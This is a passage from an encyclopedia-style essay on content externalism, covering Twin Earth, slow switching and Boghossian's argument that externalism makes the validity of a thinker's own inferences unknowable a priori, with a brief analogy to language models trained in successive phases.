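# Externalism, knowledge of valid inference, and reasoning across training phases

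## What externalism, equivocation and training phases are

Content externalism, also called anti-individualism, is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's environment or community. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge gave it its standard defences in the 1970s. Before then, most philosophers assumed, in a view associated with Descartes, that a person could suspend every belief about the outside world and still know exactly what she was thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013), the modern debate is about whether externalism allows for that kind of knowledge.

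If a person's surroundings help determine what her words refer to, she may end up using one word for two different things when her surroundings change without her noticing. She may then use the word both ways in a single argument, which will be invalid even though it seems valid to her. Paul Boghossian, an American philosopher, raised this objection to externalism in 1992, and philosophers have given conflicting replies. A similar question comes up for language models, whose developers train them in stages on different texts.

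### Validity and equivocation

An argument is valid when its form guarantees that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. "All whales are fish, all fish have gills, so all whales have gills" is valid even though whales are not fish and have no gills. Its form is "all F are G, all G are H, so all F are H." Any terms can replace the letters, as long as each letter stands for the same thing throughout.

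An argument is valid only if its form guarantees that true premises lead to a true conclusion. If water is H2O, "The glass holds water, so the glass holds H2O" cannot have a true premise and a false conclusion, but nobody could learn that by inspecting the argument. Boghossian's *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content* draws the same distinction between pairs of thoughts that merely cannot both be true and pairs that contradict each other outright.

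Now take an argument about a woman called Anna:

- Every bank in town has a vault.
- Anna is fishing from a bank in town.
- So Anna is fishing from something that has a vault.

Both premises could easily be true, but the conclusion is absurd. "Bank" means a business in the first line and the edge of a river in the second, so the argument's real form is "all F are G, Anna is fishing from an H, so Anna is fishing from a G." Equivocation is an inference that looks valid but uses one word with two contents. The content of a word or thought is, roughly, what it means, and so what it is about. An equivocation can reach a true conclusion by luck, for example if the town has dug a vault into the river wall, but that doesn't make the argument any better.

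The usual way to handle ambiguity is to treat each sense as a separate word. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, describes this as adding invisible subscripts, with "rabbit₁" for the animal and "rabbit₂" for a coward. He warns that this is an idealisation, because it assumes that a word has a definite number of distinct senses and that its set of senses never changes. Still, once we know which subscript each occurrence of a word takes, checking for equivocation is mechanical.

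The speaker usually knows which meaning she intends. If she stopped halfway through the argument about Anna and asked herself which sort of bank she meant, she would know at once. A listener may not. Boghossian discusses an example from Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye: all reindeer have four legs, Rudolph is a reindeer, so Rudolph has four legs. "Rudolph" names a reindeer in the premise and a human being in the conclusion. The listener can't tell this from the words alone, but he can ask the speaker what she meant. Externalism allows for equivocations that even the reasoner cannot find by asking herself what she meant.

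### Twin Earth

The story that made externalism famous comes from Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*. In it, a planet called Twin Earth is just like Earth, down to the English speakers and, if one likes, a duplicate of every person here. The one difference is that the liquid in its rivers and lakes, which people there call "water", is not H2O but a substance with a long, complicated formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody could tell the two liquids apart. Philosophers have since named XYZ "twater".

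Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth share every belief, feeling and private remark about the stuff they call "water". Putnam claims that the word nevertheless applies to H2O when Oscar uses it and to XYZ when his twin does. If a spaceship from Earth visits Twin Earth once the chemistry can be worked out, the crew will at first assume that "water" means the same there. After analysing the liquid, they will report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

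According to Putnam, a speaker in 1750 could use "water" for one particular liquid without being able to tell it from every other. People explain the word by pointing at samples, and they mean by it whatever is the same liquid as those samples. Determining what counts as the same liquid may take a great deal of science. An Earthman in 1750 might well have called a glass of XYZ "water". He would have been mistaken, and Putnam reckons that the scientists of his day would have needed about fifty years to find that out. Oscar and his twin are alike inside, yet their words apply to different things, so Putnam concludes that something outside them must make the difference and that meanings "just ain't in the head".

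Putnam was writing about words, and Burge and others extended his result to thoughts. When Oscar says that water is refreshing, he expresses a thought about water, and when his twin says the same words, he expresses a thought about twater. If the content of a thought settles what the thought is about, then the two men's thoughts have different contents, although nothing inside the men differs.

### The community's share

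The externalist case rests on other speakers as well as on the chemistry of liquids. Putnam says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are exactly the same. His word "elm" still applies only to elms, because other people can tell the trees apart and he is using their word. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear, sell or care about gold, but few can test it, and everyone else relies on those few.

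Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, makes the corresponding point about thoughts. A patient has many ordinary beliefs about his arthritis and one odd belief, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he gives up the belief. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, history and words running through his head, in a community where doctors and dictionaries use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments that includes the one in his thigh. Here the man makes no mistake when he says he has "arthritis" in his thigh. But Burge argues that he also has no thoughts about arthritis, because the word he picked up does not mean arthritis and it is hard to see where else he could have acquired the notion. Philosophers call this view social externalism. It allows that a person can think with a concept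 she only half understands, so long as she is ready to accept correction from people who use the word properly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a real case from the philosopher Peter Ludlow. Americans use "chicory" for the plant the British call "endive", and "endive" for the plant the British call "chicory". An American and a Briton who cannot tell the two salad greens apart may be alike in every relevant inner respect, yet they refer to different plants when each says that chicory is delicious.

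Some philosophers, including John Searle and Noam Chomsky, reject externalism altogether. Others accept it for one kind of content and add a second kind, narrow content, which the thinker's internal states alone determine. The difficulty about reasoning arises for anyone who thinks externalism is true of the contents of premises and conclusions.

### Slow switching

Oscar and his twin each use "water" consistently, so the difficulty arises only for a single person with both histories. Burge described such a case in 1988. In slow switching, someone moves a thinker between the two planets without his knowledge and leaves him on each long enough to acquire its concepts. Mulnix's *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching* contrasts this with quick switching, where the stays are too short for the traveller's thoughts to change.

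Boghossian calls his traveller Peter. When Peter asks for water on his first morning on Twin Earth, he still means H2O and has a false belief about what is in the glass. But he goes on drinking the local liquid, talking about it with local people and picking up new uses of the word from them. After a while, if externalists are right, his word "water" comes to stand for twater. Boghossian (2010), in *The transparency of mental content revisited*, reports wide agreement that Peter's thoughts concern water at first and that, after some time, at least some of them concern twater. What happens to his old concept is disputed.

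Peter notices none of it. The liquid tastes as it always did, and his neighbours say what his old neighbours would have said. Looking inward doesn't help him either, because the change is in what his thoughts are about, and externalists hold that this depends partly on things outside him. The lecture notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) quote Burge as saying that such a person would have "no signs of the differences in his thoughts".

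Suppose that Peter remembers a lake from his years on Earth, looks at the lake in front of him and reasons, "There was water in that lake, there is water in this lake, so there is water in both." Boghossian thinks that the memory still concerns water while the second premise concerns twater. If so, Peter equivocates, as the argument about Anna does. Asking himself which liquid he means will not help, because he will answer "water" both times.

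*Agent-Relative Fallacies* (2010) uses the word "billion" to show that a change of linguistic community is realistic, unlike a planet of XYZ. The word used to mean a million million in Britain and a thousand million in America. Boghossian argues that if Burge is right about the role of the community, people acquire doubled concepts all the time as they move between groups with different usage. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* records both the opinion that switching cases rarely if ever occur and the opinion that they are fairly common, especially on Burge's way of assigning content.

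### What a thinker can know without looking

Peter could find out what has happened to him if the people who moved him confessed, or if a chemist compared samples from both planets. The philosophers' question is what he can know a priori, which in this debate means without evidence from the outside world. Pure mathematics counts, and Boghossian states that knowledge by introspection does too. Looking up "endive" in a British dictionary or asking a neighbour does not count. Some philosophers dislike calling introspective knowledge a priori, and Burge himself distinguishes the two, but the argument about reasoning does not depend on the word. Many writers say "from the armchair" instead.

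Burge argues that a thinker can know a priori what she is thinking now, without having to detect it. To judge "I am thinking that water is a liquid", she has to think that water is a liquid, so the judgement makes itself true. On Earth the judgement is about a water thought, and on Twin Earth, after a long enough stay, it is about a twater thought. Peter, who travels between the planets without knowing it, is right each time. Critics reply that he still cannot rule out being on the other planet and thinking the other thought, so he does not really know what he is thinking. *The Epistemological Bases of the Slow Switching Argument* (2012) examines two principles that might support this reply and finds neither plausible.

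A thinker can know what he is thinking now without knowing whether two of his thoughts share a content, and only the second kind of knowledge bears on validity. The lecture notes compare Burge's self-verifying judgements with "I am here now", which is true whenever anyone says it. A blindfolded passenger who says "I am here" at noon and again at midnight is right both times but has no idea whether the car has moved. Peter may likewise be right about the content of each premise as he thinks it, without knowing whether the two match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* identifies this gap. In a passage that Mulnix quotes, Burge himself grants that someone who learned of the switches might not know whether he was thinking about water or twater yesterday.

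Checking the argument about the lakes requires this knowledge of a match. The claim that reflection alone always supplies such knowledge is called the transparency of content, and Boghossian objects that externalism makes this claim false.

### Language models and their training phases

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible continuation is, using a very large set of numbers called weights. It processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. In the basic kind of training, a training program gives the model some text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The model retains information from a document only as changes to its weights.

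Developers train a language model in phases, and each phase is a stretch of training on one body of data. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, such as web pages, books and computer code. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more selective body of data, such as sample conversations or one company's manuals. In some later phases, the model's answers are scored and its weights are adjusted to make the better answers more likely. The training distribution of a phase is the mixture of text in its data, meaning which kinds appear and how often.

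Each phase starts from the weights that the previous phase left and changes those same weights, so no phase has its own. Some fine-tuning methods instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, but the finished model computes with both together. The same string of text can occur in every phase. For example, a developer might pretrain a model on American text alone and then fine-tune it on British cookery books, with "endive" occurring in both. The software that splits text into tokens treats the string the same way each time, and nothing in the string records which phase it came from, although the sentences around it may differ a lot.

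It is disputed whether a model's words have content and, if they do, what fixes it. But suppose a model combines a fact from one training phase with a fact from another, and the same word occurs in both. Can the model equivocate, as Peter may have done, and would anything available to it show that it had?

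## The case that externalism makes validity unknowable a priori

Boghossian first made his objection in *Externalism and Inference* (1992). He widened the argument in *The Transparency of Mental Content* (1994) and has defended it several times since. According to Pérez Otero's *El debate entre externistas e internistas acerca de la racionalidad inferencial* (2010), Boghossian concluded in 1992 that externalism is inconsistent with the a priori character of our logical abilities, which he regards as a very important part of how we ordinarily think of the mind. He was more guarded in 1994. He maintained that externalists violate transparency to an extent that philosophers had not fully appreciated, but he only began to explain why transparency matters.

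### Pavarotti in Lake Taupo

In the 1992 story, Peter is an opera lover from Earth who once saw Pavarotti swimming in Lake Taupo, in New Zealand, and has never forgotten it. Years later someone moves him to Twin Earth without his knowledge. Twin Earth has its own singer called "Pavarotti", a different man whom Peter could not tell from the one he saw. Peter lives there long enough for his everyday uses of the name to refer to the local singer. One night he goes to a concert that this singer is giving. The next day, thinking back over things recent and distant, he reasons:

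- Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo.
- The singer I heard yesterday is Pavarotti.
- So the singer I heard yesterday once swam in Lake Taupo.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* gives the reason for thinking that the name changes its reference halfway through. Peter's thought about the lake is a memory of the man on Earth, while his thought about the concert was caused by the man on Twin Earth. Both thoughts are true, but the conclusion is false, because the singer he heard has never been near the lake. Pérez Otero advises leaving any twin Lake Taupo out of the story, in case Peter's words refer to that instead. An argument with true premises and a false conclusion is invalid, yet this one looks to Peter as good as any he has made.

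The case against externalism has six steps:

1. After a long enough stay on Twin Earth, Peter's everyday uses of "Pavarotti" refer to the singer there.
2. His memories of Earth, and the beliefs that rest on them, still concern the singer on Earth.
3. Peter can put a belief of each sort into one argument, and the two uses of the name keep their different references when he does.
4. He cannot find out by reflection that the references differ.
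5. So he cannot know a priori that the argument is invalid.
6. But a rational person can know a priori whether a simple argument of her own is valid.

Peter seems perfectly rational, so at least one assumption must be rejected, and Boghossian blames the externalist ones in the first three steps. In step 2, Peter keeps his old concept alongside the new one, which philosophers call cohabitation. Cohabitation is controversial, and Boghossian simply assumes it in his later work.

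Step 6, the last step, requires a thinker to recognize valid forms and also to tell a priori whether the particular argument in her head has one. If Peter is shown the form "a is F, b is a, so b is F", he will correctly call it valid wherever he is living, and Pérez Otero points out that Boghossian never accused externalists of denying this kind of knowledge. But Peter can't tell a priori whether his own argument has that form. The requirement covers only short arguments with simple premises, so the argument's length doesn't excuse him.

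### Two theses about transparency

In 1994 Boghossian stated the general principle behind the argument as two theses, which he repeated in 2010:

- **Transparency of sameness:** if two of a thinker's thoughts have the same content, she must be able to know a priori that they do.
- **Transparency of difference:** if two of a thinker's thoughts have different contents, she must be able to know a priori that they do.

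In 2015 Boghossian adopted a narrower formulation from Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye, which covers only a thinker's current thoughts, and only when her introspection is working normally. This does not weaken his argument, because Peter thinks both premises within a few seconds of each other and there is nothing wrong with his introspection. A defender of externalism therefore cannot blame the failure on a hazy memory of what Peter was thinking last year.

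The two theses are independent, and a thinker gets into different trouble depending on which one fails. Peter on Twin Earth is the standard case in which difference fails. In the later papers the troublesome word is "water", and Pavarotti is just the man who gets wet:

- Anyone who floats on water gets wet.
- Pavarotti has floated on water.
- So Pavarotti has got wet.

Suppose that Peter is on Twin Earth and has both concepts. If his thoughts divide as they did in the argument about the two lakes, which Boghossian admits is a simplification, then the general remark about floating concerns twater and the memory of Pavarotti concerns water. With the contents written out, the argument is:

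- Anyone who floats on *twater* gets wet.
- Pavarotti has floated on *water*.
- So Pavarotti has got wet.

The premises are now unconnected, and both would be true even if water, unlike twater, left swimmers dry. The conclusion is still true, since water does wet people, and this makes the mistake even harder to catch than the one about the singer. Peter might eventually learn that yesterday's singer has never been to New Zealand, but he will never find evidence that Pavarotti stayed dry. A thinker in this position will also see contradictions where none exist. If he thinks "water has a faint taste of iron" while remembering a lake on Earth, and then "water does not taste of iron" while thinking of his kitchen tap, he will feel obliged to give up one of the two beliefs, though both could be true.

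The change from a singer to a liquid matters for the argument. Boghossian (2014), in *Reply to Otero's "Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed"*, explains that he was always more interested in general terms like "water" than in names. Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* had persuaded many philosophers that a name is a mere tag for its bearer, so they already expected transparency to fail for names. An externalist who had to deal only with names could also set beliefs involving them aside when judging whether someone is rational. We already do this with de re beliefs, which are beliefs about a particular thing however the believer happens to think of it. For example, a man who sees the same apple once directly and once in a mirror may believe both that it is wholesome and that it isn't, and nobody calls him irrational. Boghossian grants that this might work for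 names, and remarks that most of science can do without proper names. But nobody can set aside every belief about water, gold, arthritis and everything else for which we have a general term, because there would be nothing left to judge people's rationality by.

### Paderewski and the cat

Boghossian illustrates the failure of sameness with a story that Kripke published in 1979. Its main character is also called Peter, but this Peter is not moved anywhere. He hears the pianist Ignace Paderewski and comes to believe that Paderewski is a great pianist. Later, at a political rally, he hears Paderewski again, this time as the Polish prime minister, and does not realize that he is the same man. Peter is sure that no politician could be a great musician, so he believes of the prime minister that Paderewski is not a great pianist.

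Whether Peter has contradicted himself depends on what a name contributes to a thought. According to Millianism, the meaning of a name is its bearer. In that case the two occurrences of "Paderewski" in Peter's thinking have the same content, so he believes something and its negation, and he cannot discover this by reflection. He will also reject the argument "Paderewski played last night, Paderewski leads the government, so someone who leads the government played last night", objecting that it treats two people with the same name as one. If Millians are right, the argument is valid and his objection is mistaken.

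An externalist might blame Millianism, the view that the meaning of a word is just the thing it stands for, and keep externalism. Boghossian responds with an example from the philosopher Brian Loar that doesn't assume Millianism. Paul's French nanny brings him up in seclusion. He learns the word "chat" from her without ever seeing a cat, and he accepts the sentence "All chats have tails." When he visits his cousins in England, he meets their tailless Manx cat and learns to say "Not all cats have tails." Paul is ready to accept correction from competent French speakers about "chat". On Burge's account of "arthritis", this is enough for him to express the concept *cat* with the word, however little he knows about cats. So he too holds contradictory beliefs and cannot discover the contradiction by reflection.

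Pérez Otero finds this extension confused. He thinks an externalist who is not a Millian can say that something internal to Paul also helps fix the content of "chat" and "cat", and that Boghossian assumes without argument that the externalist has little of this kind to appeal to. The objection has some force, since Paul associates different things with the two words. But it works only if these internal differences can make the contents different, and on Burge's view Paul has the same concept as the French experts, whatever he associates with "chat".

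Is failing to notice that two thoughts share a content as serious as failing to notice that their contents differ? Bozickovic's *Anti-Individualism and Transparency* describes a woman who sees a ship's bow sticking out from one side of a large building and a ship's stern from the other, and thinks there are two ships when there is only one. She believes that this ship (the bow) is an aircraft carrier and that this ship (the stern) is British, but she does not conclude that there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbour. If the content of each belief depends on which ship she is looking at, she missed an inference that was available to her. An externalist could answer that missing an inference is not a logical error. Bozickovic replies that this makes the externalist's contents irrelevant to describing her state of mind. The answer also would not cover the Paderewski and cat cases, where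 externalism implies that Peter and Paul each believe a contradiction rather than merely missing a conclusion.

### The triad

By 2015 Boghossian was presenting the problem as a paradox made up of three claims, each attractive when taken singly:

- **Logical Rationality:** a rational thinker is able to avoid simple contradictions and simple fallacies by introspection alone.
- **Illogical Peter:** Peter is unable to avoid them by introspection alone.
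- **Rational Peter:** Peter is fully rational.

These claims cannot all be true, because if Peter is rational and rational people can always avoid these mistakes, then Peter can avoid them. Logical Rationality is a claim about what a thinker is able to do, so people who commit fallacies through haste or tiredness are not counterexamples. They could have caught their mistakes by thinking again, but Peter could think again for a year without catching his.

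Every reply to Boghossian rejects one of the three claims. Tye (1998) and Burge reject Illogical Peter, Tye because he thinks the new concept replaces the old one and Burge because he thinks memory keeps the content the same while a person reasons. Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria reject Rational Peter. They say that being rational, like being moral, can be a matter of luck, and that Peter has been unlucky. Sainsbury and Tye, in their joint work, reject Logical Rationality, which Boghossian thinks would be the worst of the three to give up.

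### Lacking information and mishandling it

People can make mistakes because they lack information about the world or because they mishandle the information they have. Boghossian says that we call only the second kind of mistake "irrational." Suppose someone secretly removed a man's brain overnight and wired it to a machine that feeds it the experiences he would otherwise have had. He wrongly believes that he is in his kitchen, and nearly all his other beliefs about his surroundings are false too, but he is still thinking well. If he suddenly decided that he was a brain in a vat, he would have more true beliefs but be less rational, because nothing in his experience suggests it.

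So a person can handle information correctly and still believe two things that could not possibly both be true. Boghossian's example is the pair "water boils at 100 degrees" and "H2O does not boil at 100 degrees". Someone who knows no chemistry, or whose textbook has a misprint, can believe both without any fault in her reasoning. But she can't rationally believe both that water boils at 100 degrees and that it doesn't.

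On the traditional account, the second pair is worse because it is a contradiction, whereas the first is merely inconsistent. Two thoughts are inconsistent when they cannot both be true. They contradict each other when, in addition, one is the same thought as the other with a negation attached. On this account, handling information correctly consists partly in avoiding contradictions and logically invalid inferences.

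A contradiction is a sign that a thinker has reasoned badly, rather than that she lacks information, only if she can tell by reflection when she has the same thought twice. If she needed a chemist to tell her, she could hold a contradiction simply because she had not met the chemist. Sainsbury and Tye describe a contradiction as a specially manifest kind of inconsistency. Boghossian thinks this is too weak, because contradictions have to be discoverable "without the benefit of further information about the external world". He limits the claim to simple cases, because some contradictions are so complicated that nobody would spot them without unlimited time and memory.

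This is why Boghossian objects to externalism even though nobody minds that Peter has false beliefs about his surroundings. Most of us would say that Peter doesn't know that somebody moved him. An externalist who accepts the first five steps has to say that Peter also commits a fallacy that a first-year logic student ought to avoid. Boghossian writes that violations of transparency "blur the distinction between errors of reasoning and errors of fact".

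The problem also affects how we ordinarily explain actions. We make sense of an action by citing beliefs and desires from which it reasonably follows, and Pérez Otero reports that this was Boghossian's main reason for thinking that we cannot give up a priori knowledge of validity. Suppose Peter is thirsty, remembers from childhood that water quenches thirst, sees what he takes to be water in a glass, and drinks it. His action seems sensible. But if the remembered belief is about water and the belief about the glass is about twater, the action does not follow from his beliefs, just as it would not if he had remembered that milk quenches thirst and then drunk ink.

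Some externalists accept the demand. Robert Stalnaker wants a more thoroughly externalist account of the mind than Boghossian does, but he agrees that we ascribe thoughts to explain action and assess reasoning, and that neither task can depend on facts the thinker has no access to. He thinks externalists can meet this requirement and that the trouble has another source.

Boghossian has a good argument that the traditional account of rationality needs transparency, but he has not shown that the account is correct. An externalist may say that people can lack information about their own concepts, and that Peter does. She then needs a new way to distinguish Peter from someone who is careless, since she can no longer say that careless people are the ones who break simple rules of logic.

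### Frege's test

The traditional picture owes a great deal to Gottlob Frege, who distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, which is roughly the way the expression presents that thing. By Frege's test for sameness of sense, as Boghossian uses it, two senses *a* and *b* are the same if and only if a rational person would never accept that *a* is F while denying that *b* is F. "Water" and "H2O" differ in sense by this test, because someone ignorant of chemistry can rationally believe that water boils at 100 degrees and deny that H2O does.

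We can use Frege's test in both directions. If we know that a person is rational and treats two of her thoughts as consistent, we must distinguish those thoughts finely enough that they don't contradict each other. If we know which thoughts she has, we can judge whether she is rational. Kripke's Peter accepts that the man at the concert is a great pianist and denies it of the man at the rally. He is rational, so he is thinking of Paderewski under two senses and does not contradict himself. The Peter who was moved to Twin Earth, by contrast, would never accept something of "water" in one premise and deny it of "water" in the next, so by Frege's test he has a single sense and his argument about floating is valid. Millians and externalists get both cases wrong by Frege's standard, because they count senses according to what is out in the world.

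The externalist might reply that the test covers *any* circumstances. If we told Peter everything that had happened to him, he could sensibly say that the lake of his childhood held water and that this lake does not, which might seem to show that he had two senses all along. I don't think we should draw that conclusion. As Boghossian observes in a related discussion, we would first have to teach Peter how the two substances differ and how philosophers think this affects his concepts. If he can draw the distinction only after that lesson, his drawing it then is poor evidence that he was drawing it before.

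Frege's test has a more serious limit. It concerns what a rational person would accept, so nobody can apply it to Peter without first deciding that he is rational, and anyone who thinks he is irrational through bad luck will not accept the result. The test shows what Rational Peter and Logical Rationality together imply about content, but it gives an opponent of either claim no independent reason to believe that claim.

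Boghossian also explicitly assumes that there are facts about what a person is thinking that do not depend on who is describing her, and that contents are broadly Fregean, so that a thought about water contains a way of thinking of water and not the liquid itself. In his view, anyone who finds the Twin Earth story surprising already shares both assumptions. Frege would have agreed that what our words *refer* to depends on what is outside us, since which thing fits a given sense depends on what exists. The surprising claim, which Burge developed most fully, is that the sense itself varies with the environment.

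Stalnaker rejects the assumptions. He thinks that the correct description of someone's thoughts may vary with the describer's context and purposes, and that we can usually find a description on which the thinker's reasoning is valid. Boghossian replies that purposes and beliefs have contents too. If what Anna thinks depends on Bill's purposes and beliefs, there must be a fact about what Bill thinks, and that fact can't always depend on someone else describing Bill.

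### A narrow kind of validity

If externalist contents make Peter look illogical, we could assess his reasoning by contents of another kind. Boghossian suggests a "narrow, 'syntactic,' way of individuating the thoughts". This is easy to picture if we suppose, as he did in 1992 purely for convenience, that people think in an inner language with a mental sign for each word. Peter has one mental sign for "water", which we can call W, and it occurs in both premises. His argument is then "whoever floats on W gets wet, Pavarotti floated on W, so Pavarotti got wet". It has a valid form, and he can see that it does. If we judge rationality by this narrow validity, Peter is rational and there is no paradox. Boghossian does not claim that the approach is free of problems, and he says very little about how to work it out.

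Narrow validity is not validity in the usual sense. The argument about Lake Taupo is also narrowly valid, since the same mental sign for "Pavarotti" occurs in both premises, but its premises are true and its conclusion is false. A defender could say that a narrowly valid argument preserves truth so long as each sign stands for one thing throughout, and that whether this condition holds is a fact about the world. Peter's error would then be factual, as most people want to say. The drawback is that logic alone no longer guarantees that good reasoning from true premises will end in a true conclusion, though I think the view is still worth considering.

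We also need to know when two mental signs are the same, and we can't tell from their spelling. Kripke's Peter uses the word "Paderewski" for both the pianist and the prime minister, not realizing they are the same man. If the narrow theorist counts signs by spelling, she has to say that Peter contradicts himself, and her theory fails on the same case that was a problem for the Millian. So she must say that he has two signs that sound alike. Presumably they are two because Peter keeps his information about the pianist separate from his information about the politician, but then she has to explain what it is to keep information separate without relying on the notion of sameness she set out to explain.

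Even if she provides one, it does not follow that Peter can know about his own mental signs by reflection. In *The transparency of mental vehicles*, Murez argues that transparency is also threatened by theories that identify ways of thinking with internal representations such as mental files, which are like folders where a person collects information about one object. His reasons are unrelated to externalism. Something can be inside my head without my being able to inspect it, just as I can't inspect the enzymes in my liver. Boghossian himself remarked in 2015, while criticising Sainsbury and Tye, that we do not have access to the words of a language of thought in the way we do to the words of a public language. He has also said that he thinks of concepts as constituents of propositions, not as mental words. Both remarks are in tension with a syntactic account of when thoughts are the same.

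Finally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002) records disagreement about whether narrow content exists, what sort of content it would be, how it would relate to ordinary content and how a person's internal properties would determine it. The syntactic version avoids some of these disputes because it requires only that two thoughts share a form, whatever they mean. But a shared form may not be enough to explain anything. We say that Peter drank because he was thirsty and thought the glass held *water*, and saying that he drank because he had sign W is a different sort of explanation.

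### Who has the harder time with Peter?

Pérez Otero thinks that Boghossian has the whole matter backwards. Pérez Otero (2014), in *Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed*, claims that Peter's inference is a challenge for every theory of content, and that it gives us additional evidence for externalism if it favours either side. Internalists, who hold that content does not depend on the environment, also have to say what "Pavarotti" means in each of Peter's premises. He goes through six things they could say in the 2010 paper, and finds fault with each:

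| What the internalist says about "Pavarotti" | Is Peter's argument valid? | The main fault |
|---|---|---|
| It names one singer who is present on both planets | Yes, and the conclusion is true | It requires a very odd idea of what a singer is |
| It covers both men, as "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite | That depends on how we read "is" in the second premise | We take the name to belong to one man |
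| Its meaning is a rule that picks out different men in different surroundings | No, and Peter cannot tell | Being Pavarotti becomes like holding an office |
| It always refers to whoever Peter first used it for | Yes, but the second premise is false | Natural languages may contain no such expressions |
| It follows a rule, as in the third option, but keeps one reference within an argument | Yes, but the second premise is false | Being Pavarotti still becomes like holding an office |
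| Its two uses differ in content because of something internal that Peter could find | No, but Peter could tell | It is hard to say what the internal difference is |

Pérez Otero illustrates the option that likens the name to an office with a parallel argument: the president of the United States was once assassinated in a theatre; the politician I heard yesterday is the president of the United States; so the politician I heard yesterday was once assassinated in a theatre. This would fool nobody, because we all know that different people hold the presidency at different times. On this option, the internalist would have to say that different people can be Pavarotti at different times too.

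On the jade option, the premise "the singer I heard yesterday is Pavarotti" has two readings. If it states an identity, it is false, because neither man alone is identical with what the name covers, but the argument is valid. If it only classifies the singer, as "is jade" classifies a lump of nephrite, then both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Peter then reasons invalidly without being able to tell, which is the consequence of externalism that Boghossian objected to.

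Pérez Otero thinks the sixth option is probably the internalist's best. Peter draws the conclusion, but on this view he could have noticed that his two uses of the name had different contents, so we may fairly blame him for not noticing. It is hard to say what he should have noticed, and externalists can take this option too. They hold that a person's surroundings help determine content, but only the Millians among them hold that nothing else does, so the rest can appeal to the same internal difference. Millians have other replies, including one by Stephen Schiffer and Burge in which the second "Pavarotti" takes its reference from the first, as a pronoun would. So externalists have at least as many replies as internalists. Pérez Otero also suggests that Boghossian unintentionally strengthened the case for externalism by choosing a name, since most people feel even more strongly about "Pavarotti"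 than about "water" that the word stands for one particular thing in the world.

Boghossian agrees that transparency is a challenge for any theory of concepts, but he agrees with little else. He finds it puzzling that anyone thinks his argument was only about names, since he took care in 1994 to extend it to words like "water". For such words, internalists can offer the narrow notion of validity, and Boghossian says it is not at all obvious that this is more troublesome than what externalists offer. None of Pérez Otero's six options is quite the narrow notion, though the sixth also appeals to something internal. Boghossian spends only a few sentences on narrow validity, so the comparison he asks for has yet to be made.

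Faria defends Boghossian on this point, although he rejects Boghossian's conclusion. He objects that Pérez Otero tests six positions that no internalist holds. On all six, a change of surroundings can affect what an ordinary name refers to, or at least the name needs some unusual mechanism to prevent this. A sensible internalist, Faria argues, accepts neither claim. When Peter says that the singer he heard yesterday is Pavarotti, he means the man from Earth, as he always has, and he is wrong, just as he would be if he had mistaken a lookalike for a celebrity. His reasoning is valid, and his false premise explains his false conclusion. Faria adds that the internalist need not be a Fregean to say this. According to Kripke, a speaker who picks up a name intends to use it for whoever her sources used it for, and that intention is as much in her head as a Fregean sense would be.

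He also corrects a reading that Pérez Otero partly relies on. Boghossian says that Peter's inference is invalid, but only as something externalists must say, as part of his reductio of their view. Pérez Otero mentions this interpretation himself, but still treats it as a point against several of the six options that they make the inference valid.

Faria's plain answer agrees almost exactly with the fourth row of the table, where the name keeps referring to whoever Peter first used it for, but he drops the idea that "Pavarotti" must be a peculiar sort of word to behave this way. That helps with the objection about natural languages, but he does not discuss another objection. Suppose that Peter stays on Twin Earth for forty years, befriends the local singer and writes his biography. If the name still refers to a man on another planet, nearly every sentence of the biography is false. An internalist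 may accept that for one name. For "water", he would have to say the same about every remark Peter makes about rain, tea and the washing-up, or explain why "water" works differently from "Pavarotti". Faria does not expect the internalist to win. He accepts that any theory of content has to explain how a thinker could know the logical form of her own arguments, and he thinks at least some externalist replies do this better than the internalist one he describes.

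## The reply that no equivocation takes place

Some externalists reply to Boghossian that Peter's argument is valid. They accept that his surroundings help to fix what he thinks, but they deny that "Pavarotti" or "water" changes its content between one premise and the next. On their view, the argument's only possible flaw is a false premise, and rational people often believe false premises. These externalists therefore reject Illogical Peter, the claim that Peter cannot avoid simple fallacies by introspection. Tye and Burge both rejected it in 1998, but for incompatible reasons, because they disagree about what happened to the concepts Peter brought from Earth.

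### What becomes of Peter's old concept

On the cohabitation account, Peter keeps his concept of water and also acquires a concept of twater. His word "water" expresses the old concept when he talks about his childhood and the new one when he orders a glass of it. Burge and Boghossian both accept this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* also lists John Gibbons as a supporter. De Sá Pereira (2016), in *A Defense of Presentist Externalism*, complains that those who hold the related view that memories keep their old content seldom argue for it. He quotes Kevin Falvey, who simply finds it hard to believe that a move could cancel everything that a person's years on Earth contributed to her concepts.

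On the replacement account, the new concept displaces the old one, much as later training can overwrite what a neural network learned earlier. After long enough on Twin Earth, Peter has only the concept of twater. Tye, Ludlow and William Lycan hold this view. Tye's case rests on deference, the readiness to let other people correct one's use of a word. Once Peter has settled in, if somebody asks him what he means by "water", he will point to twater, because there is no water there. If he refers the question to the local experts, they will give the same answer. Tye concludes that Peter's word stands for twater whenever he uses it, even when he reminisces. In his symposium with Heal, Tye argued that anyone who accepts the conclusion of the Twin Earth stories about thoughts should also accept it about certain memories. On his view, the content of Peter's memory of a lake depends on where he is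 when he recalls it, not on where he saw it.

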